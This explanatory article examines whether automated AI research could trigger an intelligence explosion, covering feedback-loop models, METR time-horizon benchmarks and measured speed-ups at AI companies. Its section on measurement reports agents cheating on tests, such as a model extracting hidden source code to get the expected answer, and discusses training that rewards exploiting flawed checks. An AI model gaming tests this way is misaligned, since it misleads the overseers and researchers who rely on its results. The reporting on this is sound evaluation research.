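A singularity becomes possible only if rounds shrink fast enough. If the first round takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Adding the same modest improvement in each round would then be enough. More precisely, Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

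- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time, and
- the improvements add up to more than any finite limit.

In the discrete model, shortening the rounds matters more than making each improvement bigger. Ord considers it highly unlikely that companies could make rounds arbitrarily short.

However, an intelligence explosion could still happen without a singularity. Suppose every round takes three months, software quality starts at 1, and each round adds the square of the current level. Quality then rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, and to about 3.3 million three months later. Few people expect gains on that scale, but the example shows that a three-month training run limits how many rounds fit in a year, not how much each one can improve the software.

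Ord considers a milder course plausible, in which each round improves AI by the same proportion and the rounds get shorter until they reach a minimum length. If each round improves AI by 50%, six-month rounds make it 2.25 times better in a year, while one-month rounds make it about 130 times better. Progress accelerates while the rounds are getting shorter, continues at the much faster rate once they reach the minimum, and then slows as the technology approaches other limits.

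The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on which part of the system AI is improving. An agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon if the rest of the system stays the same. Post-training has a similar limit if the underlying model never changes.

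Returns measured over a few years can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion of the singular kind, because the outcome depends on how short the rounds eventually become. Ord still counts high returns as some evidence for one and suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times. Ord does not find slower trajectories reassuring either. If automation made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

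### Adding chips to the loop

The stock of chips keeps growing, although it is treated as fixed in the bottleneck argument, and AI could make it grow faster. AI systems already help design chips, and better designs would give more computing power per chip. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could also speed up robotics enough to automate chip production, and automated factories would produce more chips.

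Ord describes a simple version of this loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research behind each doubling. After the first doubling, the AI systems run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. In practice, each generation of chips has needed more research and investment than the last, and factories take time to build. Even so, the model shows how faster hardware could shorten each round as well as add to the workforce.

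More chips would also directly relieve the shortage of experiments. If the elasticity is 0.5 and labour is unlimited, research effort is proportional to compute, so doubling the number of research chips doubles the effort.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the slowest loop but has the highest odds, possibly because extra factories do not duplicate one another's work the way extra researchers can. Forethought considers acceleration even more likely with all three loops working together.

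The model by Davidson and colleagues divides research into sectors, and advances in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software can help design better chips, which can run more automated software researchers. Economic growth adds another feedback loop by paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single loop would be strong enough alone.

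Suppose a 10% gain in software leads to another 8% through software research alone. Each gain is then smaller than the last, so progress slows. If the same 10% eventually leads to a further 3% through better chips and larger research budgets, the total is 11%, and progress can sustain itself. But the extra 3% may take years to arrive.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if AI systems take over new tasks fast enough. This result is theoretical, and whether automation will happen that quickly is one of the main points in dispute. Their simulation also takes six years to reach a singularity, which would give people far more time to respond than a software-driven explosion would.

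### How fast the chip supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was roughly sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. How well a chip runs agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw calculating speed.

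| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold |
| Total capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |

Even without any software progress, a company whose chips improved at these rates could run 4.6 times as many AI researchers after a year but would have only 2.6 times as much raw computing power for their experiments, which could make the bottleneck worse. The imbalance would be smaller for reinforcement learning, because those experiments involve running models on many tasks and so benefit from the same improvements as the AI researchers.

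Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This suggests that the economic loop is already operating to some extent, though the money comes from investors as well as customers. The increase in spending also makes it harder to tell how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from AI assistance and how much from extra chips.

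If research labour became practically unlimited and the elasticity were 0.5, research effort would at most double and then grow only as fast as research compute. That would be about 2.5-fold a year if research compute grew at the current rate of the world's chip supply. Effort would still increase quickly, but new ideas would keep getting harder to find, and the software loop could not speed up the supply of chips. A government could slow research further by capping research compute, as some proposals suggest.

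A single company can increase its computing power faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably lies outside the frontier developers, so they have room to do this. Speeding up the growth of the total supply would be much harder. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that accelerating chip production further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

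## Which research tasks can AI systems do, and what data do they need?

Extra chips speed up automated research only if AI systems can do the work. Toner and colleagues rank this work by how easy it looks to automate, with engineering the easiest, followed by experiments, ideation and strategy. Engineering ability is also the easiest to measure. Tests become fewer and smaller further down the ranking, because right answers are harder to define.

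### Measuring ability by task length

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a logistic curve fitted to the results gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. One way to write such a curve is:

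chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If k is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. The 80% figure is realistic, since Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives recent models horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% and 3–4 hours at 80%. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because METR would need many more tasks to measure it.

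A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's even chance of success near its horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

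The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that frontier horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organisation enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. The pace depends heavily on where the trend starts:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
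|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With the old task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

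*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the new estimates, suggested that the pace had picked up because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because this expansion could not continue for long before it used a large part of the companies' computing power. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative".

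A four-month project is about 16 work weeks, or four doublings beyond one week. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI systems would reach that length around the start of 2028, slightly earlier than Chan and colleagues' projection. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, they would reach it about a year later, in early 2029. A larger uncertainty is whether a time horizon measured on METR's tasks reflects what AI systems can do in real research.

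### A test suite that models have outgrown

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's January suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

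Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The reanalysis could not test for this without more data.

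Cheating makes the measurement harder still. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

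| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other frontier models and could not fully automate AI R&D.

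Cheating also weakens the research itself. People notice when an agent fails to finish an experiment, but when an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, the result looks good and other researchers may build on it. Metavert cites a METR finding that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

### Passing code and useful code

Even honest success on a test can overstate an agent's usefulness. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source software projects and scores solutions by running the projects' tests. Whitfill, Wu and two colleagues asked whether the projects' maintainers would accept the code that passed. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject roughly half of it. An agent that solves 80% of the problems by the official score would then produce acceptable code for only about 40%.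 The agents could not respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, so some of the rejected code might need only small changes.

METR's tasks share some of this weakness. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people evaluate their work as a whole.

AI systems' time horizons may be much shorter on work inside AI companies than benchmark scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparisons use different sets of tasks, and Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Still,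 OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

If the gap between benchmark performance and performance on real work stays constant, it would delay automation but not prevent it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the benchmark trend cannot be used to predict when research will be automated, though four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a lasting slowdown.

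Outside tests give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of eleven valuable fields that include software engineering, chip design and recursive self-improvement. This low score is weaker evidence than Hong's result because the designers wanted to leave frontier models plenty of room to improve.

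### Running experiments

In experiments, working code can still give a misleading answer, which is often not a problem in ordinary programming. On METR's RE-Bench tasks from 2024, that year's agents led human experts only for the first two hours. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas the best systems in 2023 could manage only tasks that take seconds.

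Their evidence includes *PostTrainBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues that tests whether agents can carry out post-training. Post-training is a broader test than fixing a bug, because it involves choosing examples, methods and settings as well as writing code. But a benchmark has to reduce the result to a score, and the score leaves out much of what Lambert considers the hard part, which is improving one ability without weakening the others.

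AI systems do best on tasks where a score captures nearly everything that matters. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the most promising versions become the starting point for further changes. The people who set up the search only need to know how to recognise a better program. This method works well for speeding up training code, because a computer can time the code and check that its output is correct. AlphaEvolve saved 1% in training Google's own language models, which is valuable on a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

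Debugging an experiment can be much harder. The research-debugging tasks that GPT-6 failed take experienced people hours or days, so many fit within the work week that GPT-6 Astra can supposedly handle. Some failures are expected at a 50% horizon, but these also suggest that a research task's difficulty depends on more than its length, contrary to the simplifying assumption in Tadepalli's model.

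One likely reason is that some research bugs have no obvious symptoms. When a software upgrade crashed Anthropic's training jobs, the problem was obvious, and Claude could confirm its fix by checking that the jobs ran. A mistake in the training data may instead make a model 2% worse than it should be without causing a crash. The researcher then has to suspect a bug before looking for one, and work out whether the disappointing result came from a bug or a bad idea.

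### Proposing and choosing ideas

AI systems have produced good research ideas when people supplied a problem and a way to judge the answers. The clearest case is Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in April 2026. The weak-to-strong problem is how to train a capable model using supervision from a less capable one. Safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Chan and colleagues report that the AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions than human experts had.

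The agents also designed the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which made an open research question more like AlphaEvolve's search.

Language models can also help choose between ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen, Si and colleagues in which models, in some situations, predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. Anthropic has reported a similar advantage for models in judging which next step in a project is worth taking.

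Even a fairly inaccurate predictor of which ideas will work could save a lot of computing power. Suppose ten ideas in a hundred would work, and a model recommends six of those ten and 18 of the 90 that would fail. Researchers who test only the recommended ideas succeed with six out of 24, or 25%, which is two and a half times the 10% success rate they would get by testing everything.

But the model also discards four good ideas. If it has learned from past research, the ideas it misjudges may be the most unusual ones, since they have the fewest precedents. A company could then improve its success rate but miss the rare discovery that matters more than the other nine. Average accuracy on a list of ideas cannot show whether this is happening.

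The AI Scientist, a system described by Chris Lu and colleagues in *Nature* in March 2026, came up with its own research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference and often welcome preliminary work. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to present, which is a much weaker test than whether other researchers will use the result. Chan and colleagues, who include one of the system's developers, call it "an early proof of concept".

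Frontier agents did worse, making no substantial progress on the central questions of the two unpublished papers. They had to answer questions that someone else had found worth asking, while The AI Scientist could choose one it was able to answer.

### Why research taste is hard to test

METR has begun to test judgement directly. Its November update included a task in which models design new evaluations of AI systems, which Toner and colleagues count as part of research scientists' work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

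According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now produce evaluation designs that METR rates "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that none was useful, unless a design can be competent without being worth adopting. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Models appear to have improved at this task within a year but to remain weaker at it than at coding.

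Designing an evaluation is a small task compared with choosing a research programme. Testing an AI system's judgement in choosing programmes requires knowing which choices were right. Experts may disagree about this, and the most valuable ideas are often ones that experts doubted. Waiting for results takes months, and researchers see results only for the projects they funded, so they can't tell whether a rejected project would have done better.

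Luck is another obstacle. Suppose one researcher's bets pay off 30% of the time and another's 40%. An evaluator would need to see about 350 bets from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. This is feasible for small overnight experiments, but nobody makes 350 strategic decisions, such as committing a company to a new kind of model. The outcomes of such decisions also depend on what rivals do and how much money is available.

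These problems also apply to human leaders, whose reputations may rest on a handful of successful bets, so the lack of a good test doesn't show that people have a strategic ability that AI systems lack. But without a good test, it is hard to tell when an AI system has become the better choice, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### From human text to checkable results

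Research tasks that are hard to test are also hard to train AI systems to do. Language models first learned mostly from human-written text, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers can also pay experts to demonstrate good work, but this becomes less useful as models approach the experts' level, and people may struggle to demonstrate how to do research better than any person can.

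Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, offer a way around both limits. In mathematics and coding, a program checks the answers a model generates, and developers use the results to train the model through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, learned to reason this way, for example. The method needs no human solutions, so it can in principle take a model beyond human ability.

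Reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes a hundred attempts, there is about a 90% chance that all of them fail and training has no success to reinforce. Developers therefore need many problems that are difficult but that the model can sometimes solve. Long research tasks also take a lot of computing time, since a hundred attempts at a three-day experiment use 300 days.

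AI systems can help produce the data needed to improve them. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, far more than the employee could have built alone. If models learn useful skills in these environments, better AI systems would help produce more of the data needed for further progress, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

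The quality of the checks then limits training. An agent that exploits a bug to pass a test gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so careless training can teach models to cheat. Where no program can check the answer, developers can ask a language model to grade it. But METR's results on philosophical arguments suggest that these grades are least reliable for work that is hardest to check in other ways. A model trained on them could learn to get higher grades without improving its judgement.

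### Outside the AI laboratory

AI research is unusually well suited to checkable feedback because its experiments run on computers. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. If a software test takes ten minutes, an agent can run 144 tests in a day, each informed by the one before. If growing and measuring a cell culture takes two weeks, a laboratory can complete only 26 such experiments in a year, one after another. It can run many cultures side by side, but this does not save time when each experiment depends on the last. Living cells also vary, so the laboratory has to repeat each experiment to find out whether a difference is real.

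A good simulation could replace some of these experiments. But building one requires data from real cells, and someone has to check its predictions against new experiments.

Many office jobs pose a different problem, sometimes called the last mile, in which a general model may have most of the skills a job needs but lack information specific to the workplace. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because real work usually draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing projects. Little of this information is on the internet. AI companies have plenty of it for their own research, but a hospital or an engineering firm may never have recorded why its staff make the decisions they do.

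AI systems could therefore master AI research well before they master most other work, and anyone judging by the rapid progress inside AI companies would then overestimate how quickly the rest of the economy could change. There is some evidence that this gap would not last. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. If other fields improve as fast as software, a tenfold difference in time horizon is a little over three doublings, or about a year at the current pace. Automated researchers might also discover methods that learn from far fewer examples, which would help most where data are scarce.

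### The tasks most likely to hold research back

Tasks are most likely to remain bottlenecks if their results arrive slowly, occur rarely or depend on somebody's judgement. Routine engineering meets none of these conditions, so the large gap between how AI systems perform on engineering tests and in real engineering work will probably shrink as companies collect more examples of their staff's work. Interpreting a surprising experiment is harder to classify. It often requires judgement, but a follow-up experiment can show whether an explanation was right, and developers can train on that result.

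Designing evaluations could hold research back for longer, because a good evaluation has to measure something that people care about and existing tests miss. Much of the other automation also depends on evaluations, because agents can improve whatever somebody can score. A shortage of trustworthy scores would therefore limit the research that companies can hand over to agents, even if the agents were excellent at everything else. The improvement METR measured over the past year is a reason to doubt that this shortage will be permanent.

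Choosing the direction of research looks like the hardest task to automate. A frontier company learns only a few times a year whether a major research decision was right, and running more agents does not make those results more frequent. AI systems could instead learn to choose directions from thousands of small experiments, which produce results quickly and which automated researchers could run by themselves. This would work only if skill at choosing small experiments carries over to large ones. It may not, since the transformer, for example, has only modest advantages in small training runs.

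## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI systems can speed up research long before they can choose its direction, because researchers can spend the time that agents save them on the decisions still left to them. The speed-up is hard to measure because only AI companies know how fast their own research moves, and the easiest quantities to count, such as lines of code, are poor measures of scientific progress.

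### What the companies count

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

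AI's share of code depends on which code is counted. An earlier analysis, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, put the share at about 50% for merged code, but probably closer to 90% if every useful script was included, even those run only once. Anthropic's figure of 80% is for merged code.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa lists possible reasons. AI systems may use more than twice as many lines of code as a person to do the same job. They may also write a lot of low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which might be worth 5–20% as much as ordinary code. And some code may be written because people enjoy directing coding agents, and contribute nothing to research.

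Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 800. If the new code is twice as wordy, the 800 lines are equivalent to 400 of the old ones. If 250 of those 400 are low-stakes code worth a tenth as much, the day's output is worth 175 of the old lines. The engineer is 1.75 times as productive, though the line count rose eightfold.

A reader of Kwa's note raised another difficulty. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. An agent that wrote code instantly would then let the engineer finish twice as many projects and merge twice as much code, but not eight times as much. An eightfold rise therefore means that either engineers are using code in place of other work, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, or much of the extra code adds little.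 Kwa still concludes, from standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree.

The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads is more closely related to research. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but it doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. It could be smaller if nobody would otherwise have done many of the tasks Claude leads.

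OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar measures. The median user of coding agents in the company's research organisation consumes more than $600 worth of AI work a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents' total running time overtook researchers' working time only after the start of June, and by mid-August it was about three times as long.

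Agents also seem to have removed some everyday obstacles. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But people still steer much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of the text agents produce.

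OpenAI's most relevant measure, the number of experiments each researcher runs, reached a record in August. The company's computing power had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much AI assistance contributed to the record. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

### Experiments and surveys

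To find out how much AI helps, researchers have to compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. METR did this in a trial that randomly determined whether AI was allowed. Experienced open-source developers were about 20% slower when they used AI tools, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the data came from February to June 2025, when Claude Code was new and agents could not yet work alone for long.

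METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If half of all developers worked twice as fast with AI and the other half gained nothing, a trial that most of the first group avoided would show almost no effect, even though the average effect was large. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. And it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer was running several agents at once. Becker and colleagues concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI tools and probably underestimated it.

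Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to study records of work already done with agents. In February 2026, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent. By this method, the staff finished the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI.

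METR treats such figures as an upper limit on productivity gains, partly because they cover only tasks people chose to use an agent for. If an engineer does 40% of the job five times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes about 1.5 times as fast.

People also use AI for tasks they would once have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the company did not gain four years of research. For a survey it described in May 2026, METR therefore asked people separately about the speed of their work and about its value to them, their team or their managers.

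Anthropic tried to avoid the same problem in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The company asked them how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

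In a review published in May 2026, METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR found the survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

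Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a much lower estimate than Anthropic's staff. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that AI had the same effect as making the staff work about 1.55 times as fast. Greenblatt also thinks well-informed employees who had considered the question carefully would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

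By October, answers in informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack channels went as high as 12, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR gave these polls little weight because people answered without much thought. Estimates for one company in one year run from about 1.5 to 12. Better models probably account for some of that spread, but nobody knows how much.

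### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can estimate AI's effect on research by tracking how fast models improve, without asking people how productive they feel. If AI speeds up research, each year of work should improve models more than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

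The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

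The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated its progress in those years, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading.

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. Public models alone would leave room for that argument, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But a jump may still explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well.

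A jump can come from a single discovery or a larger model, whereas a steeper slope means research is still moving faster. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research. METR also thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Reinforcement learning could be one such cause. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities in general began to improve faster in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of its four measures showed the change. The fourth was a test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

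*nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models drove the 2024 acceleration and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. On this account, Anthropic's recent acceleration is the same one-time gain from reasoning models, a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents were not good enough in 2024.

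METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence about AI's role. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. AI systems had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task on their own.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter. Still, the result seems to have surprised METR, whose team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The finding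 that Anthropic is progressing faster is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

### From faster models to faster researchers

A doubling in the pace of progress implies that researchers' productivity more than doubled, because researchers are only one of the inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of this productivity gain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

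Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training runs keep growing at the old pace, doubling total progress from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, triple their old contribution. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, their contribution would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

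Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. If research labour and research compute matter equally, and research compute grows no faster than before, then effective labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. A twofold to threefold speed-up therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this estimate because new ideas are getting harder to find as Anthropic uses up the easier ones faster, and suggests that the figure may now be around 10, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

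Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The polls are imperfect evidence, which makes the agreement less impressive. The calculation also assumes that research compute did not grow any faster.

### How much of the credit belongs to computing power

Tadepalli (2026) disputes that assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If researchers can prepare ten ideas in the time one used to take, a company that kept the same experiment budget would leave most of the new ideas untested. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation for Anthropic's progress, but its public findings do not rule out faster growth in *research* compute.

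Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive. If research compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.14. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.87, making it four times as fast overall. This is two doublings in speed, of which the productivity gain accounts for 1.1 and the extra compute for 0.9.

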